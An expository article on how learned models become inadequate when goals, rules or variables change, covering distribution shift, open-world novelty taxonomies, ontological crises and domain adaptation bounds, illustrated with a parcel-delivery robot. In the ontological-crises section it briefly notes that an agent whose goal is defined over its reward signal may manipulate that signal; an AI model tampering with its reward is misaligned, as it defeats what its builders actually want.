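# Robustness of learned models to changing goals, rules and variables

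## How a learned model comes to be inadequate

A learned model is a predictor or decision-maker whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or experience. Spam filters and many robot controllers are learned models. A model's robustness is how well it keeps doing its job when its situation differs from the one that produced its training data. Such differences are common, since a model may be used for years, during which a hospital may buy a new scanner, a machine part may wear, or users may come to want something else from the model. The model can then become inadequate even though every part of it still works as it did when it passed its tests.

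### Fitting a model to one situation

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the average error on those examples is low. But the developer wants the error to be low on future examples too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) states at the outset the assumption that connects the two, which is that the training data and the data the model receives in use share one distribution, so every kind of example is as likely to appear in one as in the other.

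Describing models that act requires more terms, which come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying things and collecting rewards. A *state* is the condition of the world, such as where a robot stands and how full its battery is. An *action* is a move the agent can make. *Transitions* are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. The *reward* is a number the agent receives as it acts, and the *policy* is the part of the agent that maps its observations and goal to an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

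This set-up is usually called a Markov decision process. As Balloch (2024) explains in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, it assumes that the agent has complete information about the current state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that neither the transitions nor the reward change over time. Researchers often drop the assumption of complete information and give the policy a partial observation instead of the state. The assumption of constancy is harder to drop, because without it the best policy can change over time.

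A finished policy may contain only the resulting choice of action for each situation. For example, it can map "parcel loaded" to "take the bridge" without containing the bridge's reliability or the penalty for each step.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels between two buildings. It receives a reward of 20 for each delivery and a penalty of 1 for each step. The bridge route takes 8 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. The step penalties apply even when the delivery fails, so the bridge has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 8 = 11. The long route takes 14 steps and always succeeds, so its value is 20 − 14 = 6. Training under these conditions produces a robot that takes the bridge, which is the better route as long as its success probability stays above 0.7.

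**Rules** determine which actions the environment allows and how it responds to them. If the bridge deteriorates until only half the crossings succeed, its value falls to 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. The long route is now better, and a robot that keeps using the bridge earns 4 less per delivery than it could. Balloch's experiments include a simple rule change in a small grid world. A yellow key opens a door at first, but after some moment unknown to the agent, only a blue key does. The agent cannot see that the lock has changed and has to find out by trying the keys.

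The **goal** is what counts as success, as set by the reward, the instruction or the success test. If electricity becomes cheap and the owner charges only 0.1 per step, the bridge is worth 19 − 0.8 = 18.2 and the long route 20 − 1.4 = 18.6. The long route is now the better choice, although both routes are as long and as reliable as before. Both values have also risen, so a robot that keeps taking the bridge will earn more than before despite being on the wrong route.

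**Variables** are the quantities that affect outcomes, whether or not the model observes them. Suppose the bridge floor is wet on half of all trips, at random, and crossing succeeds with probability 0.98 when it is dry and 0.4 when it is wet. A robot with a moisture sensor takes the bridge on dry trips (value 11.6) and the long route on wet ones (value 6), for an average of 8.8. For a robot without the sensor, the bridge has a 69% chance of success and a value of 5.8, so its best policy is to always take the long route, for a value of 6. More training on the same inputs would not close the gap of 2.8, because no policy that uses only those inputs has a higher average value.

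| Situation | Bridge | Long route | Best policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Rule change: bridge succeeds at 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Goal change: steps cost 0.1 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Floor wet half the time, no sensor | 5.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Floor wet half the time, with sensor | 11.6 dry, 0 wet | 6 | 8.8 |

Outside such examples, the changes tend to occur together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose destination determines the reward, while weather and daylight affect what its cameras pick up and the road surface alters how it responds to the controls. The car can observe some of these facts directly but has to infer others. Slippery ground is a standard example of something that has to be inferred. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) describes a wheeled robot whose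 speed depends on its load, the torque on its wheels and the friction of the terrain, which is hidden from the robot and can change during a task.

Robot arms that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can fail badly when the goal changes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models that score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, and changed the object named in the instruction from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arms tended to go for the original object. On a group of single-object tasks, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well without the instruction as with it.

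The likely cause is the training data. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that in LIBERO the scene almost determines the instruction, so a policy can score well from the images alone, and training does little to make it use the instruction. In November 2026, Singh and Kanjilal's *RageVLA* still found the weakness on LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant. When objects were moved or tasks changed, six earlier models had average success rates between 0.00 and 0.11, while the *RageVLA* model, trained on rearranged scenes, averaged 0.55. Some published scores probably overstate the problem, since they depend on which instruction the tester gave the model. When one leading model was re-evaluated with the instruction from the changed task's own file, it scored 0.26 on changed tasks, compared with 0.01 on the leaderboard, which is still poor given that it nearly saturates the original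 benchmark.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

A pure predictor takes no actions, and the literature classifies the changes that affect it by how the data change. *Distribution shift* is the general term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given an input.

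Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under *label shift*, the distribution of outcomes changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change over time in P(Y|X), though *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) applies the term to any unforeseeable change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which would include all three.

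Label shift is the least intuitive of these, and the standard example is medical. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but it is more common, so the same image now indicates a higher chance of pneumonia. If the true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for every image by about 53, and an X-ray that meant a 1% chance in August means roughly 35% in January. A model that still assumes the August rate will underestimate the chance of pneumonia in every doubtful case, so Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real January rate is above 5%.

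The label shift assumption suits problems in which the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, however, that covariate shift and label shift can both hold at once when the input fully determines the label.

Whether a change is covariate shift or concept drift depends partly on the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts whether a bridge crossing will succeed, and the success rate is 0.98 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a wet one. If the floor was wet on one training trip in twenty, the overall success rate was 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.95, the figure the example began with. Then the weather changes, and the floor is wet half the time. If the model's inputs include a moisture reading, this is covariate shift, because wet trips are more common but the success rates on wet and dry floors are the same as before. If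 its only input is "bridge", this is concept drift, because the success rate for that input has fallen from 0.95 to 0.69.

A model can also become inadequate because its training data covered too short a period. *Learning from Data Streams* does not count a regular seasonal cycle as drift, since hot summers and cool winters are part of the pattern to be learned. That is reasonable for a model trained on several years of data, but for a robot trained only during one dry summer, the first winter is still a change.

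Covariate shift is often harmful, even though the relation to be learned stays the same. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a "zoom-in" drift, in which the data concentrate in a region that was previously thinly populated and where the model has only a rough approximation. If one trip in twenty is wet, a hundred training crossings contain about five wet ones, which is weak evidence for telling 0.4 from 0.7.

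These categories stop applying where training contained no examples at all. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of a change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined for inputs outside the training distribution's range. If the robot never crossed on ice, its training data do not determine a success rate on ice, so there is no answer to whether ice has "changed the relation". They propose comparing each new input mainly with nearby old ones. Lipton and colleagues note that a model cannot be corrected using only unlabelled data from the new situation unless one assumes something about what has stayed the same.

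A change of goal fits none of these categories, because the data need not change. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) proposes the term "criterion drift" for cases in which the learning criterion changes but the data do not, and notes that this affects learning in the same way as a change in P(Y|X). However, a monitor on a deployed model that compares this week's floor readings and crossing results with last month's will detect no change on the day the step price falls to 0.1.

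### Inadequacy that does not show

Even a change of rules can go unnoticed for a long time. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies faults in parts that the current policy never uses, such as a joint that a robot arm does not need for its present job. As long as the policy stays the same, the healthy and faulty systems produce the same distribution of observations, so passive observation cannot tell them apart. The two-route robot can miss a change in the same way. While the penalty per step is 0.1, it takes the long route. The bridge decays to 0.5 in the meantime, but the robot does not notice because it is not crossing the bridge. When the owner restores the old penalty of 1 per step, the robot relies on its old experience and returns to the bridge, where it now earns 2 instead of 11.

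Improvements in the environment can go unnoticed just as easily. Balloch gives the example of a commuter who never tries other roads and so never learns that a once slow intersection now clears quickly. In one of the grid-world tests, lava that used to end the episode became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut. Some of the learning methods found it and others never did. If someone shortened the robot's long route to 6 steps, that route would be worth 14, but the robot would keep crossing the bridge for its usual 11, and a check for falling performance would not detect the change.

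### Langley's problem and three ways to respond

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) defines the problem of coping with such changes, drawing on a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. An agent has expertise that lets it perform acceptably in some range of environments. Sudden, unannounced changes then degrade its performance, and it has only limited experience of the new conditions. The agent must determine when the environment changed and what revised expertise will make its performance acceptable again. This definition applies whether the original expertise came from training or from a programmer.

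Langley adds that the changes must last long enough to be worth learning about, and that the revision must come before the next change. Since only some aspects of the world will have changed, relearning everything would waste time. In a later paper, *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) traces the difficulty to two assumptions behind most trained agents: that the environment will not change in important ways, and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate and appropriate. In his example of a drone over the Amazon, a spider's web in a rotor or a bank of fog can make both assumptions false.

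The formulation covers the rotten bridge well. It is less suited to the shortened long route, where nothing gets worse, or to cheap electricity, where earnings rise. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, want systems not only to recover their performance but also to get better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does.

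Work on the problem falls into three kinds of response, and what separates them is how much of the agent changes after deployment.

In *out-of-distribution generalisation*, the model has to perform well without learning anything after deployment. The robot with the moisture sensor manages this when the weather changes, because "bridge if dry, long route if wet" is right however often it rains. A robot that always takes the long route also manages it in a way. It earns 6 whatever happens to the bridge, but while the bridge is sound it earns 5 less per delivery than it could. Kirk and colleagues warn that there is probably no way to improve generalisation in every setting, and that gains in some settings may reduce performance in others. They also see a practical advantage in a model that never changes, since in high-stakes uses every update would require an expensive audit.

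*In-context adaptation* leaves the weights fixed but lets behaviour depend on information gathered during use. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π(a | o, C), where the choice of action a depends on the current observation o and a context C, which may hold recent actions, rewards, instructions or retrieved memories. If a floor stays wet for hours, a robot that cannot sense the water can still use a failed crossing in the morning as a reason to take the long way at noon. But a context can become outdated. Fifty successful crossings last month are good evidence about a bridge unless it has since changed, in which case they are misleading. The policy must therefore determine whether the bridge has changed.

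*Continual learning* repeatedly updates a model's weights as data or tasks change. Langley doubted that reinforcement learning could do this in the field, because it may need millions of runs, more than a physical robot can perform without a simulator. This objection applies less to in-context adaptation, where the long training happens beforehand. Continual learning must also determine which old knowledge to keep. Cossu and colleagues distinguish new conditions that extend what a model has learned from those that contradict it. Adding a third building to the robot's round is an extension, so the model should retain the old routes. If a bridge now fails half the time, that contradicts the old estimate, and the model should forget that estimate unless someone repairs the bridge.

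An agent can combine these responses, but even one that keeps learning must be able to generalise. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it would not be safe to deploy unless it performed reasonably well when it first encountered the new conditions.

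## Listing the changes that would break a model

A change can break a model only if it affects something the model depends on. Whoever maintains the model therefore needs a list of those things before using it. For an agent, the entries come from the parts of its decision problem: the inputs it receives, the actions it may take, how the environment responds to them, the test of success, and the behaviour of other agents. Each entry also records its value in training and how far that value could change before a different policy became better. The list for the two-route robot without a moisture sensor looks like this.

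| Dependency | In training | The long route (or a new one) becomes better if |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Parcel signal only; floor wet on 5% of trips | the floor is wet on more than 48% of trips |
| Permitted actions | Bridge and long route | the bridge closes, or a third route worth more than 11 opens |
| Responses to actions | Bridge succeeds at 0.95 in 8 steps; long route takes 14 | bridge success falls below 0.7, or the long route shrinks below 9 steps |
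| Success test | 20 per delivery, minus 1 per step | a step costs less than 0.17, or a delivery earns more than 120 |
| Other agents | None on the bridge | traffic adds more than 5 steps of waiting per crossing |

Each limit assumes that the other entries keep their training values. A pure predictor needs a shorter list. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment machine learning*, names four things that most research on such models holds fixed: the possible classes, the input features, the data distribution and the objective. Software can extract some of the assumptions of an agent that plans with an explicit model of its actions, but for most trained policies a person has to write them down.

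### Control equivalence

Many changes on such a list can leave the policy correct. If the bridge's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the value of crossing drops from 11 to 8, but the long route is still worth only 6. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, call this relation between the old and new environments *control equivalence*. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward an agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s. An action is near-optimal if its Q is within a tolerance ε of the best available. Two environments are control-equivalent, relative to a family of goals, if they have the same near-optimal actions for every goal in the family and in every state. A policy that always chooses near-optimal actions in one environment therefore does so in the other, and needs no change.

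Whether the sound bridge and the 0.8 bridge are equivalent for the robot's present goal depends on the tolerance ε. With ε = 0 they are equivalent, since crossing is the only optimal choice in both. With ε = 3 they are not, because both routes are near-optimal when the bridge succeeds at 0.8, but only the bridge is near-optimal at 0.95. Crossing is still acceptable in both cases. Yamin and colleagues point out that one action may still work in both environments when their sets of near-optimal actions overlap. Equivalence is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to justify leaving a policy unchanged.

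The family of goals matters more. Suppose the owner may cut the penalty per step to 0.5. Crossing the sound bridge is then worth 15, against 13 for the long route. If the bridge's success rate also falls to 0.8, crossing is worth only 12 and the long route is better. Either change alone would have left the robot's choice correct. In general, the break-even success rate is 1 − 0.3c, where c is the penalty per step, so the bridge must be more reliable when the penalty is lower.

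Equivalence also doesn't guarantee that the result is good enough. If the owner needs at least 9 per delivery, no policy restricted to these two routes can achieve that with the 0.8 bridge, so someone has to repair it.

An experiment on CartPole shows how hard it is to guess which entries matter. CartPole is a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) listed the quantities that define this world, including gravity (9.8), the pole's length (1.0), the force of a push (10) and a sideways force on the cart (0). They then changed some of them while a near-optimal agent kept simulating the old world. To their surprise, reasonable changes to gravity or push force did not reduce the agent's performance, although its predictions of the next state got worse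 as the push force moved away from the assumed value. A sideways force did reduce performance, because it can change which way the agent should push. That force had been zero in training, and a person drawing up a list is most likely to forget entries of that kind.

### Novelty depends on the agent and the task

The CartPole result also explains why a situation can be called new only relative to an agent and a task. Boult and colleagues count a state of the world as novel when it differs from every state the agent has experienced by more than a threshold, and both the measure of difference and the threshold depend on the task. They apply a similar test to what the agent observes, and separately ask whether the agent treats the observation as new. The three tests can give different results. A bridge that rots while the robot is using the long route is an *imperceptible* novelty, since nothing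 the robot observes has changed. A glitch in a moisture sensor can produce a *faux* novelty, a strange reading from an unchanged world. A novelty is *ignored* if the agent fails to register it, which may be harmless.

Regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned, distinguishes further kinds of novelty. The bridge at 0.8 is a *managed* novelty because the robot's unchanged choice still earns at least as much as any alternative. A novelty is a *nuisance* when regret measured against the best policy with full knowledge of the world differs sharply from regret measured against the best policy using only the agent's observations. A robot without a moisture sensor forgoes 2.8 per trip when half its trips are wet, but this counts as regret only by the first measure. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring. The same advice applies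 to an owner deciding whether to blame the policy or buy a sensor.

*NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents in open worlds, gives a simple example of how novelty depends on the agent. Flipping the layout of a room is novel to an agent that assumes a fixed map, but perhaps not to one that measures distances with a laser scanner.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object that if novelty is defined relative to an agent, two agents can't face the "same" novelty unless they have had identical experience. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. Their definition suits a buyer comparing several robots, but someone responsible for one robot needs to know what is new to that robot.

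### The SAIL-ON taxonomy

The most developed taxonomy came from SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme on open-world novelty that ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the final version, with an example from chess for each of its eight types. The right-hand column adds a matching example for the robot.

| Type | Chess | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
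| Objects | The board gains columns | Parcels arrive in heavier crates |
| Agents | The opponent has a new opening strategy | A faster robot joins the round |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Pedestrians start to stop on the bridge |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The loading bay moves nearer the long route |
| Interactions | A capture also removes the capturing side's piece | Two robots that meet on the bridge block each other |
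| Environment | All pieces advance a square every three turns | Rain becomes frequent |
| Goals | A win requires capturing one piece of each type | The owner cuts the step price |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A gate shuts for an hour after heavy rain |

The types have no order, although researchers in the programme called them a "hierarchy". The groups that built test cases applied the informal definitions differently, so Molineaux and colleagues wrote formal tests. For example, a new property of parcels counts as object novelty only if it affects an action, a process, an event or the score, so a new wrapping colour would not count if none of these depends on colour.

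The taxonomy has gaps as a checklist for a single model. "Actions" means the actions of others, and the formal test excludes changes to what agents of the model's own type can do, so this type doesn't cover a robot that loses its reverse gear. The taxonomy also has no separate type for changes to the agent's own sensors. "Goals" informally means mainly the aims of other agents, but the formal test covers any change in how performance is calculated, which would include the owner's new step price.

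According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, Langley sorts changes into spatio-temporal, structural, process and constraint transformations. Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, proposes sorting them by which variables an intervention alters and what role those variables play in generating the environment. Kejriwal and colleagues instead classify open-world learning itself, into weak, semi-strong and strong forms. They focus on "structurally unexpected" changes, which a system has to detect, characterise and adapt to.

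Knowing the type of a change seems to help people more than it helps agents. SAIL-ON teams built agents that could characterise a novelty, but Holder and colleagues report that this did not significantly improve adaptation. They also found no clear way to predict how difficult a task would be. People can therefore use a taxonomy to notice that nobody has tested for, say, a change in other agents' behaviour, but not to rank the eight types by danger.

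### What a list leaves out

No list of this kind can be complete. Boult and colleagues argue that a set of worlds together with any enumerable set of transformations between them is by definition a closed world. Molineaux and colleagues' system can generate infinitely many novelties, but only ones that its language can express. Boult and colleagues prefer an implicit definition, a function that determines whether a given input is novel without generating the novelties first. Someone still has to choose the measure of dissimilarity, and Boult and colleagues also warn that a new state may affect a task in unforeseen ways.

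In practice, people don't know which changes are coming. Zhou considers a model that monitors a forest for disease using sensor signals. In principle, its developers could simulate every possible change and train on the results, but an insect new to the region may bring a disease that nobody thought to simulate. This is one reason to want robustness to unlisted changes too. Lists also tend to treat changes one at a time, so they can miss the effects of combined changes, such as the cheaper step together with the weaker bridge.

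### When the variables themselves change

**An input disappears.** In Zhou's forest, sensors stop sending when their batteries run out. Losing an input can also add a dependency to the list. If the robot loses its moisture sensor, its best route comes to depend on how often the floor is wet, which did not matter before. If the floor is wet half the time, a sensor stuck on "dry" is worse than no sensor. The robot always crosses and earns 5.8, but if it detected the failure, it could take the long route and earn 6.

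Preparation has to happen while the input still exists. If some inputs will survive, Zhou describes training a reduced model on them alongside the full one, by minimising

Σ(w·x − y)² + Σ(wˢ·xˢ − y)² + αΣ(w·x − wˢ·xˢ)² + γ(‖w‖² + ‖wˢ‖²)

Here x holds all the inputs, xˢ holds the surviving ones, y is the correct output, and w and wˢ are the weights of the full and reduced models. The first two terms are the models' errors. The third pulls the reduced model towards the full model's predictions, and the last keeps the weights small. When the other sensors fail, the reduced model is ready to use, and its predictions can supplement those of a new model trained on the replacement sensors.

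If none of the old inputs will remain available, it helps to install the new sensors shortly before the old ones fail. Data from the overlap can be used to learn a map from new readings to old ones, so that the old model can run on reconstructed inputs. A suitably weighted combination of its predictions and those of a new model has a cumulative loss provably comparable to that of the better model. If there are no remaining inputs and no overlap, the old model is of no use and training starts from scratch.

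**A new cause appears.** Suppose the owner demolishes a building that sheltered the bridge, and wind now blows on 40% of trips. Crossing succeeds at 0.95 in calm air and 0.5 in wind, or 0.77 overall. The bridge is still worth 7.4, so the old policy remains the best one for a robot without a wind gauge. With a gauge, the robot could take the long route on windy days and average 9. The gauge would therefore add 1.6 per trip, which the owner can compare with its price. A check on the current policy alone would miss this gain, because the robot is already taking the better route given its current inputs.

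**A category splits.** A forest model may have labelled two diseases as one because its sensors couldn't distinguish them. The usual way to find a new class is to look for anomalies, which assumes that members of the new class are stranger than the odd members of known ones, and this is doubtful when the new class was previously part of an old one. As of 2022, Zhou knew of only one study of this case, and it was very preliminary. Holder and colleagues describe a later method by Zhao and colleagues, which sets aside inputs that the current model should reject, looks for additional features that separate them from the known classes, and then trains an enlarged model. More examples of the old inputs would not be enough if those inputs lack the information needed to distinguish the classes.

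### Ontological crises

A split can also affect the goal. Suppose "delivered" turns out to cover both parcels that arrive intact and parcels that arrive broken. The old definition leaves unclear whether a broken parcel earns the reward of 20 for delivery.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what states the world can be in, and its goal may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each of those states. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the utility function may no longer be defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal refers to things that the new model may not contain.

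One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the builders want in the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal. He instead looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and gives each new state the expected utility of the old states it corresponds to.

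To find φ, de Blanc represents each ontology as a finite set of states. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, leads from old states to new ones. With subscript 0 for the old ontology and 1 for the new, the maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

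φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give the same prediction as the new model, and the same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts the two translation maps step by step to reduce the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

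De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the new ends mapped to the old ends, and the new middle square mapped about equally to the two old inner squares. The right-hand square kept its utility of 1 and all the others got 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

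The corridor is an easy case because the goal square has its own sensor reading, yet even there the search found several different local optima. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite sets of states, requires the sensors and actions to stay fixed, and takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also can't tell a broken parcel from an intact one if the two deliveries look alike to the robot and lead to the same next steps. Both will then map to the old state "delivered" and inherit the full 20. Somebody has to ask the owner why they want the parcel, because the method matches only the structure of the two models, which doesn't include that reason.

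A later paper, *Natural Latents* (2025), addresses when concepts can be translated between models. It considers two agents that learn different models of the same environment, each with its own latent variables, which are unobserved quantities used to explain the observations. It gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and the guarantee tolerates small violations of them. This could help a designer choose concepts that are safer to build a goal on, but it doesn't address what to do about a goal whose concepts fail the conditions.

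## Estimating the error of an unchanged model after a shift

A list of dependencies gives the point at which each change would make another policy better. Once a change has happened, the maintainer also needs to know how often the unchanged model is now wrong. Comparing its outputs with the correct ones would show this, but correct outputs can be slow or expensive to obtain. For example, a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. Inputs arrive with every new case, so the maintainer may try to estimate the error from them alone.

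### The same inputs with different errors

Suppose the delivery robot has a cheap moisture sensor. The floor is wet on half of all trips, and the sensor reads "wet" on 90% of wet trips and 30% of dry ones, so 60% of all readings are "wet". A robot that treats every reading as correct is wrong about the floor on 20% of trips. It mistakes a wet floor for a dry one on 5% of trips and a dry floor for a wet one on 15%. Now suppose the share of "wet" readings rises to 78%.

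If this is covariate shift, each reading is as likely to be correct as before. A "wet" reading is false 25% of the time and a "dry" reading 12.5% of the time, so the error is 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 22.25%. If it is label shift, the sensor works as before but the floor is wet more often. The floor must be wet on 80% of trips, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14%. If instead the weather is the same but the sensor has become oversensitive, reading "wet" on 96% of wet trips and 60% of dry ones, 78% of readings are still "wet", but the error is 32%.

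| Situation | "Wet" readings | Floor wet | Wrong about the floor | Earnings per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 50% | 20% | 7.7 |
| Covariate shift | 78% | 61% | 22.25% | 6.9 |
| Label shift | 78% | 80% | 14% | 6.3 |
| Oversensitive sensor | 78% | 50% | 32% | 7.0 |

The earnings assume that the robot takes the bridge after a "dry" reading and the long route after a "wet" one. After the change, the robot earns least under label shift, even though it is wrong least often there, because a wet floor makes the bridge worse however well the robot detects it. Regret, which is how much less the robot earns than one with a perfect sensor, does rise with the error rate. It is 0.8 per trip under label shift, 1.3 under covariate shift and 1.8 with the oversensitive sensor.

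Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that knowing the training distribution and the new distribution of inputs exactly is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. It also takes an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible P(Y|X) in the new data. Label shift is such an assumption, and so is covariate shift if every new input could also have occurred in training. But the two lead to different answers, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other, and collecting more unlabelled readings does not show which one holds. Without any assumption, a robot that sees 78% "wet" readings might be wrong about the floor on every trip or on none.

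Practical estimators therefore rest on an assumption, stated or not. One simple estimator averages the model's confidence in its answers. In the sensor example, a well-calibrated model is 75% confident after a "wet" reading and 87.5% confident after a "dry" one. After the change, its average confidence is 77.75%, which suggests an error of 22.25%. This is the error expected under covariate shift, but the estimator gives the same figure even if the real cause is rain or a faulty sensor.

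Garg and colleagues offer a better estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labelled examples from before the shift to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of those examples below it equals the model's error rate on them. It then estimates the error after the shift as the share of new examples below the same threshold. Across image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their own theorem implies that it must still fail under some shifts.

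Knowing how the data arise can narrow the choice of assumption. The floor causes the reading, which favours assuming label shift but does not rule out a faulty sensor. Checking a few cases can rule that out. If someone inspects the floor on 100 trips, the measured error rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 14% from 32% but barely enough to distinguish 14% from 22%.

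### The domain adaptation bound

The inputs can still help to limit how large the error might be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper bound for classifiers with two possible outputs. They call the training situation the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Let H be the class of classifiers from which the training procedure chooses. Every classifier h in H then satisfies

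ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The *source error* ε_S(h) is the error in the old situation, which an ordinary test on held-out data estimates.

The *divergence* d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on the source inputs and at some rate on the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in H. Measuring it requires no labels, because disagreement depends only on the classifiers' outputs.

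The *joint error* λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. Measuring it requires labels from the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, this rate is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

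To estimate the divergence, one can train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than chance, the divergence is about 0. If it separates them perfectly, the divergence is 2, so half of it is 1 and the bound is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. With finite samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow and is larger for more flexible classes. A more flexible class can also increase the divergence, because it can separate samples that a simpler one cannot, but it may contain a classifier with a lower joint error.

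In the sensor example, H contains only four rules: believe the sensor, believe the opposite, always answer "wet" and always answer "dry". Believing the sensor and always answering "dry" disagree exactly when the reading is "wet", which happens on 60% of trips before the change and 78% after it, so half the divergence is 0.18. Believing the sensor is the best single rule, with a joint error λ of 0.20 + 0.2225 under covariate shift and 0.20 + 0.14 under label shift. The bound is therefore 0.80 under covariate shift, where the true error is 0.22, and 0.72 under label shift, where it is 0.14. The bound holds but is far too loose to use as an estimate. Calculating λ here would also require already knowing the target error.

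The bound is more useful for showing what a claim of robustness depends on. If λ is small, the target error can be large only if the source error or the divergence is large, and the maintainer can measure both. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both situations, and there is no reason to expect training on the source alone to produce a good one for the target. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of moving a spam filter to a new user. This is reasonable to try because users mostly agree on what counts as spam, which is a reason to believe that λ is small. A change of goal can change which labels are correct, and so make λ large, while the divergence stays at zero.

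*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) compares bounds that use many other measures of divergence, and most of them also contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that these conditions are still needed under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Their results apply to any learning method that receives labelled examples from the source and only unlabelled inputs from the target. If either the divergence or the joint error is large, covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when the other is small. In both cases, for any such method there are problems on which, with probability at least one half, it gets at least half of the target cases wrong, however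 many examples it receives.

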